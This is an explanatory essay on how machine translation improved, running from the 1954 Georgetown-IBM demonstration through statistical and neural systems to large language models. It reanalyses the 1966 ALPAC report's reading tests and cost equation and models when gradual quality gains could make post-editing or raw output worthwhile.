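# Machine translation: quality gains and when it became practically useful

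## How machine translation works and what counts as useful

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language to another. The idea is almost as old as the computer, and researchers have pursued it with four broad types of system. A rule-based system uses dictionaries and grammar rules that people have written. A statistical system picks the most likely translation based on phrase frequencies in existing translations. A neural system uses a single trained neural network to turn the source sentence into a translation. A large language model is also a neural network, but its developers train it on text in general, and it can do many things besides translate.

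In 1966 a US government committee, ALPAC, found that there was no useful machine translation, but a very large public now uses it. Steady gains in measured quality may have led to a sudden jump in use, perhaps with the move to neural systems in 2016, or use may have grown gradually as people learned to read and correct imperfect output.

The four types of system translate differently and so fail in different ways, and readers forgive some failures more easily than others. The German sentence *Es gibt ein Problem* can serve as an example for all four. Word for word, it says "It gives a problem", but it means "There is a problem".

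### Dictionaries and rules

The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, held on 7 January 1954 at IBM's headquarters in New York, was the first public showing of a working machine translation system. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a dictionary of 250 stems and endings and a program with six rules. Each entry gave at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes that determined which rule the program applied and which neighbouring entry it checked before choosing an equivalent or reversing the word order. For instance, the Russian stem *ugl-* was translated as "angle" or "coal" depending on the ending that followed.

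The same rules can handle the German sentence. The dictionary would list *es* with the equivalents "it" and "there", and *gibt* with "gives" and "is". *Es* would have the code 121, which makes the program check the next word for a 222 and, if it finds one, choose the second equivalent. *Gibt* would have that 222, and also a 141, which makes the program check the previous word for a 242 and, if it finds one, choose the second equivalent, so *es* would need a 242 as well. *Ein* and *Problem* have one equivalent each, which the program copies to produce "There is a problem".

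The German word for "child" is neuter, so *Es gibt mir ein Buch*, said of a child, means "It gives me a book". The same codes produce "There is me a book" because the rule for *es* checks only the next word. A linguist can add a rule that checks for *mir*, then more rules for the sentences that the new rule mistranslates. Much of the later work on rule-based systems took this form, as developers added analysis of word endings, then of sentence structure, then some information about meaning.

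The audience at the 1954 demonstration saw none of this trouble. Newspapers reported that Léon Dostert, head of Georgetown's language institute, predicted machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. But the sentences that most impressed journalists, on law, politics and military affairs, were translated using dictionary entries and codes written for the event. Hutchins concludes that the demonstration made good automatic translation look much closer than it was, and that the inevitable disappointment led the sponsors to set up ALPAC.

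### Counting existing translations

Around 1990 a group at IBM dropped the hand-written rules. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated every sentence in one language as a possible translation of every sentence in the other, with some probability, however small. For a German sentence *g*, the program searches for the English sentence *e* that maximises

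Pr(*e*) × Pr(*g* | *e*).

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that the English sentence would occur in English. The program estimates it from English text alone, by counting which words follow which. The second factor, the translation model, is the probability that a translator would produce this German from that English. To estimate it, the program needs pairs of translated sentences.

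IBM's group took about three million pairs of French and English sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Nobody marked which words corresponded. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated the probability of each way of matching the words in a sentence pair, used the results to revise its estimates, and repeated the process. It arrived at *le* and *la* for "the". Because a statistical system learns the usage in its source texts, it also arrived at *bravo* as the most likely translation of "hear". English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!".

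The early models translated word by word, which works poorly for *es gibt*. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compared systems that translate phrases, where a phrase is any sequence of consecutive words. The paper uses *es gibt* as an example of a phrase that belongs in the phrase table even though it is not a grammatical unit. The program splits the sentence into phrases, translates each one, reorders them if necessary and scores the result. The probability of a phrase pair is a ratio of counts.

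Suppose, with invented numbers, that "there is" occurs 1,000 times in the English half of the translations and matches *es gibt* in 600 of them, a probability of 0.6. "It gives" occurs 50 times and matches *es gibt* in 20, a probability of 0.4. The translation model therefore scores "there is" only 1.5 times as high. But if "There is a problem" is 500 times as probable in English as "It gives a problem", multiplying the two ratios puts it ahead by 750 to one. Most of that lead comes from the language model, and no one had to write a rule about *es*.

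On 28 April 2006, Google announced an online statistical translation system for Arabic and English. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, explained that the company fed its computers billions of words, whereas most commercial systems at the time relied on linguists to define vocabularies and grammars. Google dates the launch of Google Translate to 2006.

### Neural networks

A phrase-based system translates pieces of a sentence largely independently and then fits them together. In 2014 several groups trained a single network to do the whole translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes an encoder that turns the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and a decoder that writes the translation from that vector. A short sentence such as *Es gibt ein Problem* fits easily, but a sentence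 of fifty words has to fit into a vector of the same length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck.

Their remedy, attention, keeps one vector *h* for each source word. Before the decoder writes its *i*-th word, it calculates a weight α for every source word, with the weights adding up to one, and blends the vectors accordingly:

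*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ.

Before writing "There", a trained network can put most of the weight on *es* and *gibt* together, so that both words influence the choice. It then uses the source and the word "There" to choose "is", then writes "a", and so on. The network stores what it has learned in numerical settings, which training has adjusted to make the translations in the training data more probable. It has no table that pairs *es gibt* with "there is", so developers cannot fix a single mistake by correcting an entry, as the makers of a rule-based system could.

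Google moved its Chinese-to-English service to a neural system in September 2016. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (Popescu-Belis, 2019) reports that the other large online services had done the same by around the end of that year. The change from statistical to neural systems was much faster than the earlier one from rules to statistics.

The networks of 2016 were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence in order and each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed this constraint. Each layer computes a new vector for every word as a weighted blend of all the words at once, so *gibt* next to *es* gets a different vector from *gibt* next to *er* ("he"). Two words at opposite ends of a long sentence are one step apart, whereas a recurrent network needs as many steps as there are words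 between them. The decoder still writes one element at a time, but training can run in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

### Large language models

Large language models also use the Transformer, but their developers don't have to train them on translations. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, studied a Google model trained on text in many languages without matched sentence pairs. They put a few example translations before the sentence to be translated and let the model continue the text. A prompt for *Es gibt ein Problem* would contain a few German sentences with their English translations, then that sentence and a space for the model to fill. The most likely continuation is "There is a problem". They found that the quality of the examples mattered more than anything else about them.

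Soon a plain request was enough to get a translation. In *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT how best to word the request. For distant language pairs, they had it translate first into a language with plentiful text, then into the target language. PaLM still lagged behind dedicated translation systems in 2022, but in 2023 ChatGPT with GPT-4 translated about as well as commercial ones.

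Unlike the older systems, a language model can also take instructions along with the text. For example, a user can tell it that *Es gibt ein Problem* is an error message and has to be short, or that the sentence opens a letter to a customer. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that systems in WMT, the yearly research competition in machine translation, would receive instructions on how to translate each text.

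### Three uses with different demands

Hutchins's history *The precursors and the pioneers* shows that the three main ways of using machine translation were proposed before any machine could translate. In 1947 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a computer would be worth having even if it produced an "inelegant (but intelligible) result" for scientific texts only. This use is gisting, or reading raw, uncorrected output to learn roughly what a text says. In 1950 Erwin Reifler, a scholar of Chinese, proposed a human "post-editor" who would pick the right meaning from those the machine offered and put the words in order. In post-editing today, a person, usually a professional translator, corrects machine output, often for publication. A year after Reifler's proposal, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel judged accurate, fully automatic translation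 out of reach for the foreseeable future, but he saw a possible use for machines where the vocabulary is small, as in the messages of pilots and meteorologists. The third use, publishing raw output, is easiest to defend in cases like these.

The alternative to machine translation depends on the use. Someone who wants the gist of a web page would mostly have gone without a translation. Kenny (2018) makes this point in *Sustaining Disruption?* about free online translation, whose users were perhaps never likely to pay for a human translation and could tolerate unreliable language. For them, a sentence like "It gives a problem" is good enough. A post-editor would otherwise translate the text from scratch, so machine translation is useful if correcting it takes less time. Fixing one "It gives" takes a few seconds, but rebuilding every sentence on a page can take longer than a fresh translation.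 A publisher of raw output has to be willing to answer for its mistakes.

These uses can't quite be ranked by the quality they require, with gisting at the bottom, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Popescu-Belis reports that neural systems sometimes left out source words, including negations, and that users found this hard to spot. If a system drops the "no" from *Es gibt kein Problem mit den Bremsen* ("There is no problem with the brakes"), a post-editor can catch the error by checking the German, but a reader who doesn't know German can't. That matters more to someone buying the car than to someone browsing a forum. For a buyer who only needs the gist, a clumsy translation that keeps the negation is better than a fluent one that loses it.

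When machine translation became useful therefore depends on the use, the language pair and how serious an error would be. Och told the first users in 2006 that the system worked better for news than for novels and that they should probably not try poetry. He added that Arabic was especially hard because its words take many forms and must be moved long distances in translation. Shortly before the shift to neural translation, Prószéky reviewed the history of rule-based and statistical systems in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*. Judging them by whether they could produce high-quality translation for the European Union, he concluded at stage after stage that the results were "still not good enough". By then, the public had had free online translation for well over a decade, since the search engine AltaVista began offering rule-based output in 1997.

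### A jump in quality and a jump in impact

A discontinuity here means a single step that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. Google's *Found in translation*, which announced neural translation for eight languages in November 2016, claimed a discontinuity in sentence quality, with more improvement in a single leap than in the previous ten years combined. A discontinuity in impact would be a step of that size in what people do or earn, such as the amount of text they translate by machine, the hours translators spend per page, or trade across a language border.

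Machine translation can improve in quality without becoming more useful, and vice versa. A large gain in quality changes little for a reader who wanted only the gist and could already get it from the old output, or for a publisher who still finds the new output too risky. AltaVista's 1997 service used a type of system that was decades old, but it made translation newly available for free to anyone with a web browser.

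Kenny describes this in terms from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. A sustaining technology improves on the measure that existing customers care about. A disruptive one starts out worse on that measure and wins new customers by being cheaper or more convenient. Kenny finds elements of disruption in free online translation and in the early statistical systems, which were at first considerably worse than the rule-based systems they later displaced. Neural translation looks to Kenny more like a sustaining technology, since researchers judged it from the start by BLEU, the automatic score they had used for its predecessor. If that is right, the largest step in quality and the largest change in who used machine translation may have come almost two decades apart. However, Kenny's graph of these developments is labelled "totally fictional". A real one would require comparable quality measures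 for every type of translation and full information on every translation market, which Kenny doubts anyone has.

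## The 1966 ALPAC report and its measurements

By the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade, most of it from Russian into English. The foundation's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and two former machine translation researchers who, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with the field.

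The committee published its findings in November 1966 in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines*. It accepted that an agency could fund such research either out of scientific interest or because the work clearly promised to cut costs soon, substantially improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee concluded that the agencies had mostly funded it for practical reasons, so it examined translation as a whole before it examined machines.

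The ALPAC report found no shortage of translators, and the committee wrote that the problem was not "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation". The government's Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and the committee met no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translators. English was already the main language of science, and a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less.

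The committee called machine translation "nonexistent" because it defined the term as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to *useful* text in another language, with no human translation or editing. In that sense, it wrote, "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text". Its main argument was that everyone who had tried to produce usable translations had ended up hiring post-editors. The Georgetown University project had done so in 1962, after eight years of work. So had the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, which was producing about 100,000 words of post-edited Russian every working day. The committee called the Air Force's work "machine-aided translation" and agreed that it existed. But under the committee's definition, post-editing could only be evidence of failure, however much text people produced with it. Only raw output could qualify as machine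 translation, and its usefulness depended on how well people could read it and what it saved them.

An earlier draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, already has the definition and the verdict in almost the same words, with a gap below them marked "To be filled in with recent examples of MT". The samples of bad output in the published version, probably its best-known pages, therefore illustrate a conclusion the committee had already drafted, and are weaker evidence than the measurements.

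### Reading raw output

The samples show the problems readers faced. In an article on space biology, the Air Force system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". The Russian words can mean either. When the program could not select between two equivalents, it printed both, so a list of plants included "onion/bow".

The committee drew on a preliminary account of a large reading test, which Orr and Small (1967) described in full in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*. They recruited 384 graduate students in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering to read English translations of complete Russian journal articles. Each student read a third of the articles for their field in human translation, a third in raw output from the Air Force system and a third in post-edited output. Different groups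 read different versions of each article, so every article was tested in all three. Students answered multiple-choice questions placed between the pages of text and could look back for the answers.

In physics, students answered 83.6 percent of the questions correctly with a human translation and 75.6 percent with raw machine output. They needed about 87 minutes for a third of the material in human translation and 110 minutes in raw output. ALPAC reported that students using raw output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower, and that their comprehension level was 29 percent lower.

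The 29 percent is the fall in correct answers *per ten minutes*, from 7.47 to 5.30, so it reflects both lost time and lost accuracy. The share of correct answers fell by only 9.5 percent. That slightly understates the loss, because each question had four options and a student who had understood nothing could still expect to get a quarter of them right. Allowing for guesses, the loss is nearer 14 percent. Accuracy fell further in the other two fields, by 15.7 percent in earth sciences and 17.1 percent in electrical engineering. Post-editing recovered much, but not all, of the loss. In physics, students with post-edited texts were 3.1 percent less accurate than those with human translations and took 12.6 percent longer.

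ALPAC described raw output as "slow and painful reading", while Orr and Small, looking at the same results, called it "surprisingly good". They wanted someone to test whether practice in reading raw output could replace post-editing, and thought some of their data suggested it could. The disagreement is partly about standards. The committee described the field's practical goal as English indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing. Output that yields three-quarters of the right answers falls far short of that goal, but it may be enough for a physicist deciding whether a Russian paper is worth a proper translation.

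The committee also ran its own experiment. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966), the committee's psychologist, compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on cybernetics. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well each rated 144 sentences. They saw the sentences one at a time in random order, and nobody saw two translations of the same sentence. Raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (ordinary, clear English), and timed themselves with a stopwatch. They then read the original, or a careful English version of it in the undergraduates' case, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. A lower score on this second scale meant a more faithful translation.

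The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that readers could grasp the general idea "only after considerable study". All three human translations were clearly better than all three machine translations on fidelity too.

The scores of human and machine translations overlapped much more for single sentences than on average. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published human translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton", which reads well but is wrong. One of the programs produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine". The undergraduates found the human sentence easier to read (8.33 against 7.00), but judged that the original added far more to it than to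 the machine's version (5.67 against 2.00).

Carroll also reported that raters took about twice as long over machine-translated sentences as over human ones. ALPAC used this ratio in its economic analysis, although it is a poor measure of how much longer people take to read a machine-translated document. The recorded times included choosing a score as well as reading. If choosing a score took equally long for every sentence, the reading times alone differed by more than a factor of two. But the raters saw sentences in isolation, and a garbled sentence is much harder to work out without the sentences around it. Orr and Small's students, who had whole articles with their figures, needed 27 percent more time for machine translations in physics, 26 percent in earth sciences and 15 percent in electrical engineering.

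### The price of correcting it

ALPAC took its cost figures mainly from a study of the Air Force operation by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The Joint Publications Research Service had a public price of $16 per 1,000 English words. Since 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 English ones, this comes to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement |
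|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | about $40 | Good |
| Post-edited machine output | $36.18 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $32.94 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | Fair |
| Raw output | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

Post-editing was slightly cheaper than the Air Force's own translators and much more expensive than the government's translation service. The true gap with the service was probably wider, because the post-editing figure left out overhead and the cost of the equipment. The committee said it was "at a loss to understand" why the Air Force did not use the service.

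Bad translation explains only part of this gap. Post-editing made up 31 percent of the $36.18, and another 40 percent went on what the Air Force called recomposition, which meant putting together the final pages with their figures and equations. If the program had made no mistakes and needed no post-editing, the Air Force would still have paid about $25 per 1,000 words, more than the translation service charged for finished work. To match the service's price, this office would also have needed a cheaper way to produce the pages.

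The committee also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the service's translations were better. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten documents, five from each source. The service's documents ranked higher overall, but with so few documents the difference could have been due to chance. All but one of the judges gave last place to the same Air Force document, a rough draft by a human translator.

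To compare post-editing with translating, ALPAC sent two excerpts from the same book on cybernetics to 23 people, most of them working translators. They translated one excerpt from scratch and corrected raw machine output for the other. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference.

Individual speeds varied widely around the average. Translation speeds ranged from 4.2 to 19.5 words a minute, while post-editing speeds ranged only from 3.9 to 12.7. By the committee's figures, the four fastest translators worked 34 percent slower when post-editing, and the four slowest worked 37 percent faster. The 37 percent figure is too low because the committee divided the gain by the group's post-editing speed. Relative to each group's translation speed, the individual results show a loss of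 36 percent for the fastest four and a gain of 59 percent for the slowest four. ALPAC tentatively concluded that post-editing would waste a good translator's skills but could help a slow one.

There are further reasons to be tentative. Everyone translated the same excerpt and post-edited the other, so any difference in difficulty between the texts is mixed up with the difference between the tasks. Sorting people by their speed on a single text also exaggerates the contrast, because some of the four fastest were probably just having a good day and would have slowed down on the next text whatever the task. Later experiments had much better output to work with, but even this small one makes it plausible that the benefit of post-editing depends on who does it.

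Of the 20 translators who said whether they would post-edit regularly at a lower rate than they got for translating, 11 said yes without conditions, and six of those would have accepted half their translating rate or less. Only one of the 11 would have broken even at the rate they named. The committee wondered whether translators set little value on their time or had exaggerated how long post-editing took them.

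### How many readers before raw output stops paying

Raw output was by far the cheapest option, at $7.63 per 1,000 words for typing in the Russian, running the program and printing the result. But it shifts work to the reader, and readers have salaries. ALPAC put the trade-off into an equation:

*S* = *C*ᴴ − *C*ᴹ − *W* · *N* · (*T*ᴹ − *T*ᴴ)

*S* is the saving from raw output, in dollars per 1,000 words. *C*ᴴ and *C*ᴹ are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words. *W* is what an hour of a reader's time costs the employer, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*ᴴ and *T*ᴹ are the hours each reader needs for 1,000 words of human and machine translation.

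For human translation the committee used the service's $21.60, so raw output starts $13.97 ahead. It put an analyst's time at $10 an hour. Arthur D. Little had found that people read good English at 200 words a minute, which is about 0.08 hours per 1,000 words. The committee doubled this to 0.16 for raw output, citing Carroll. Each reader therefore loses 0.08 hours, or 80 cents. With one reader, raw output saves $13.17 per 1,000 words. With ten it saves $5.97. The saving disappears at

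*N* = 13.97 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 17.5,

so the break-even point, where raw output costs as much as human translation, lies between 17 and 18 readers.

One agency told the committee that it made 175 copies of most of its translations. At 175 readers, the equation gives a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words, and ALPAC concluded that too few documents had a small enough readership to justify running the machines. This calculation counts each copy as one reader, but elsewhere in the report the committee complained about translations that nobody reads and recommended a study of how people used them. If one recipient in ten read a document from start to finish, 175 copies would mean 17 or 18 readers, which is the break-even point.

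The reading times matter even more. Extra time per reader is the only thing in the equation that counts against raw output, so if it shrinks to a quarter, the break-even number of readers quadruples. ALPAC's main text quoted a measurement of people reading whole documents, who were 21 percent slower in physics, but ALPAC did not use it in this calculation. Orr and Small's published times show that "21 percent slower" means readers covered 21 percent fewer words per minute. They therefore needed 27.3 percent more time, which puts the break-even point at 64 readers. If the phrase meant 21 percent more time, each reader's delay would cost about 17 cents per 1,000 words and the break-even point would be 83 readers.

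The calculation also contains two errors. First, it gives costs per 1,000 Russian words but reading times per 1,000 English words, although 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 in English. Correcting this alone lowers the committee's break-even point from 17.5 readers to about 13. Second, it sets the analyst's pay slightly too high, at $60 a day, when $12,000 divided by 220 working days is $54.55. With both errors corrected, the break-even point is about 14 readers using Carroll's ratio and 52 using Orr and Small's, so the choice of reading test still changes the result almost fourfold.

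None of these versions includes the cost of misunderstanding. The physics students who read raw output spent more time and got fewer answers right, but the equation includes only the time. A crude correction is to assume that readers could make up what they had missed by reading longer at the same rate. Getting as many correct answers from raw output as from a human translation would then take about 41 percent more time, and with ALPAC's other figures the break-even point falls from 64 readers to 43. This assumption works for information that a reader failed to find and can go back for, but not for a mistake that the reader never notices, which could be harmless or ruin a research project.

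The equation also leaves out delay, which would count against human translation. The average document spent 109 days in the Air Force's post-editing operation, largely in production, editing and queues between the steps. A scientist who could use the raw printout would have avoided most of that wait. ALPAC knew of two attempts to give analysts raw output and judged both unsatisfactory. But *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) reports that scientists at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, and at Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, chose machine translation when they could have had human translation.

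The committee offered its cost estimates "with diffidence" and asked for better ones. It also acknowledged that a rough machine translation should be compared with an equally rough human one, dictated and left uncorrected, but it had no cost figures for those. With the numbers it did have, the equation supports a narrower conclusion than the one people remember. Raw output was already cheaper in 1966 for a document with a handful of readers who could tolerate the English. It was not cheaper, at any plausible reading time, for a document that hundreds of people would read closely.

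### Criticism, and what happened to the money

Hutchins objects first to the scope of the inquiry. ALPAC considered the needs of US government agencies that wanted to read Russian, and ignored other languages and the translation needs of commerce and industry. The narrow scope matters because much of the economic case rested on two conditions few other buyers shared, a pool of 4,000 translators at a fixed low price and scientists who could find most of the literature in their own language.

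He also finds the comparison of samples unfair. The committee invited readers to compare its four samples of recent output with sentences from the Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954, and said the older ones were more readable. But the 1954 program only had to translate sentences prepared for it, while the newer systems had to translate an unfamiliar article. ALPAC also did not mention that two of the four systems were still experimental prototypes. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect the strongest evidence. Orr and Small tested an operational system on ordinary journal articles, and their readers still did worse with raw output in all three fields.

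The third complaint concerns money. ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins points out that this total included $59,000 for the committee itself, grants to a British group and nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research in Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. Much of the Air Force's share may have gone on computer equipment. He thinks $12-13 million is closer to what the agencies spent on machine translation research in the United States. Even the lower figure is about what the government paid for a year of translation, and most users of the machine output wanted someone to correct it.

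Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and did not seem to justify the funding, and that ALPAC was right to call for more basic research and for machine aids for human translators. One such aid, used at the German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, had impressed the committee. A computer there printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, in the order in which they appeared. In a trial with four translators, those without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average. By ALPAC's rough estimate, using the glossary was cheaper than post-editing.

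The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science but saw no case for supporting practical machine translation. Before the report was published, some feared that agencies would read it as a reason to cut computational linguistics too, so the Academy asked Pierce for a statement. In July 1966, he suggested $2.5-3 million a year for the field.

Funding had begun to shrink before the report appeared. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project closed in 1964. Air Force spending was erratic, peaking at just over $2 million in 1964 and falling to $680,000 the following year. After 1966, Wayne State University continued a project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins nevertheless says the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, although in a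 later history, *Machine Translation*, he writes that most research funding stopped for a decade. Troike, writing ten years after the report, thought that its conclusion was not strictly justified but that the funding cut was timely, because the existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. Research continued in Europe and Japan, where the demand for translation was different.

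## How a smooth gain in quality could produce sudden usefulness

ALPAC's equation had a break-even point, a number of readers above which raw output cost more than human translation. Other uses of machine translation have break-even points too. If quality slowly rises past such a point, people who had no reason to use machine translation one year have one the next. Machine translation could then seem to become useful suddenly, even though it had improved gradually. Simple arithmetic shows when this would happen.

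### Correcting or starting again

Suppose that checking machine output takes a translator *r* seconds a word, that a share *e* of the words is wrong, and that each repair takes *c* seconds. Translating from scratch takes *t* seconds a word. Correcting the output saves time when

*r* + *e* · *c* < *t*.

Suppose a translator takes one second to check each word of a machine translation, ten seconds to repair each wrong word, and three seconds per word to translate from scratch. Correcting the machine translation then takes as long as translating from scratch when 20 percent of its words are wrong.

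| Words wrong | Seconds per word to correct | Compared with translating from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.0 | 67% more time |
| 21% | 3.1 | 3% more time |
| 19% | 2.9 | 3% less time |
| 10% | 2.0 | 33% less time |
| 5% | 1.5 | 50% less time |
| 0% | 1.0 | 67% less time |

As the error rate falls from 21 to 19 percent, the faster option changes from translating from scratch to correcting the machine's output. For a text of 1,000 words, which takes 50 minutes to translate from scratch, using the output at 19 percent saves only 100 seconds, and each further percentage point saves another 100. The number of translators using the machine would therefore jump at around 20 percent, while working time would start to fall gradually. Above 20 percent, a translator who is free to ignore the output gains nothing from improvements, so the advance from 40 to 21 percent would not change working time.

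Zhou, Chelba and Li (2020), in *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, also found that industrial users mostly wanted to know which sentences they could use as they stood. If a user's limit is an edit rate of 0.3 (roughly three words in ten need changing), it makes no difference whether a sentence's rate is 0.7 or 0.5, because either way it goes to a post-editor.

The inequality also limits the gain from better output, because even perfect output takes *r* seconds a word to check. The translator in the illustration can therefore never work more than three times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this point about *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks in which an expert reviews the model's draft. Review took 27 percent as long as doing the task alone, so an instant and perfect draft would make the expert about 3.7 times as fast.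 With one draft per task from GPT-5, the gain depended mostly on how long failed drafts took to fix. The expert would be an estimated 1.12 times as fast if they had to redo every failed draft from scratch, and 3.56 times as fast if fixing failed drafts took no time.

For decades, the cost of correcting machine translations was often too high. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1991) collected several trials in which post-editing did worse than human translation. With the Canadian system Taum-Aviation, translation cost 7.9 cents, compared with 10 for a human translator, but revision cost 6.8 cents, compared with 3 for a human translation. Including preparation and proofreading, machine translation cost 18.3 cents and human translation 14.5.

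Parra Escartín and Arcedillo (2015), in *Living on the edge*, looked for the break-even point at a Spanish translation company. Ten staff translators translated some sentences of a software manual from English into Spanish from scratch and corrected a rule-based system's output for others. The eight whose results were usable averaged 1,099 words an hour from scratch and 1,329 when correcting, or about 3.3 and 2.7 seconds a word. Suggested translations with a BLEU score above 45 saved time. Those between 35 and 45 took slightly more time than starting from scratch, and those below 35 took much more. The inequality predicts this gradual slope on both sides of the break-even point. The figure of 45 doesn't transfer to other studies, though, because the scores compared the output with each translator's own corrected version, which it resembles more than it would an independent translation.

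Checking took time even when the translators changed nothing. All but one of them spent longer on machine-translated sentences they left unchanged than on unchanged sentences from the company's store of approved translations, perhaps because they trusted the machine less. If so, *r* can fall as trust grows, even if the machine's output stays the same.

The time spent on a translation can also fall because people check carelessly. The inequality assumes that a translator finds every error. In an example in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), however, the share of errors found after *s* units of checking is 1 − 1/(1 + 2*s*), with the formula's other parameter set to 1. One unit of checking finds two-thirds of the errors, two units find four-fifths, and no amount finds them all. In the same example, handing work to an AI system can benefit a worker while harming the institution responsible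 for the result. A measured saving in time is therefore evidence of usefulness only if the corrected text is as good as before.

### One bad sentence in a long text

Publishing raw output comes closer to producing a real jump, because one bad sentence can spoil a whole text. If each sentence is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a text of *n* sentences is free of errors with probability *p*ⁿ. For texts of 20 sentences, this gives:

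| Sentences right | Texts with no wrong sentence | Texts with at most two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.9% |

Raising sentence accuracy from 90 to 99 percent gives a tenth more correct sentences but almost seven times as many faultless 20-sentence texts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to some level *s*. That length is ln *s* ÷ ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step, or here per sentence. A text has an even chance of being faultless at about 7 sentences with 90 percent accuracy, 14 with 95 percent and 69 with 99 percent.

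Because errors compound across sentences, the share of error-free texts rises steeply, but not suddenly. Suppose developers halve the share of wrong sentences every three years, starting from 10 percent. The share of 20-sentence texts with no errors then rises from 12 percent to 36, 60 and 78 percent over nine years. The share for 200-sentence texts follows almost the same path about ten years later. Greater length delays the rise without making it faster, so a sudden change would still require a sudden fall in errors.

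A whole text is much less likely than a single segment to need no editing. In the blind comparison *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters edited 37 of 150 segments machine-translated from German into English. If errors were independent, about one in 290 texts of 20 such segments would need no edits. The raters edited fewer of the human translations, but the segment they changed most was a human translation.

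Errors in real texts are probably not independent. A system that lacks the vocabulary of a contract will mistranslate it repeatedly. Suppose that 95 percent of all sentences are right, but nine texts in ten have 99 percent of their sentences right and the tenth has 59 percent right. Then 74 percent of 20-sentence texts are faultless, twice the 36 percent expected if errors were independent. As quality improves, the texts that suit the system become publishable well before the average would suggest and the others well after, so the change is spread over more years.

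The best evidence on this comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, rather than from translation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on software tasks fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord noted that success would fall more slowly with length if the tasks were a mixture of easier and harder ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks. All the attempts at a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent, because some tasks suited an agent better than others.

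Length can also make each step less accurate. Sinha and colleagues found that language models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps. Similar effects could occur when a language model translates a whole document at once, but not in older systems that translated each sentence separately.

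Usefulness also depends on how many errors a reader tolerates. Someone who accepts up to two bad sentences in 20 gets a usable text 21 percent of the time when 80 percent of sentences are right, and 68 percent of the time when 90 percent are. That rise is also steep, but it happens at a much lower level of accuracy. For a reader who gets a little value from each correct sentence, there is no threshold, and going from 90 to 95 percent makes the text about 6 percent more valuable.

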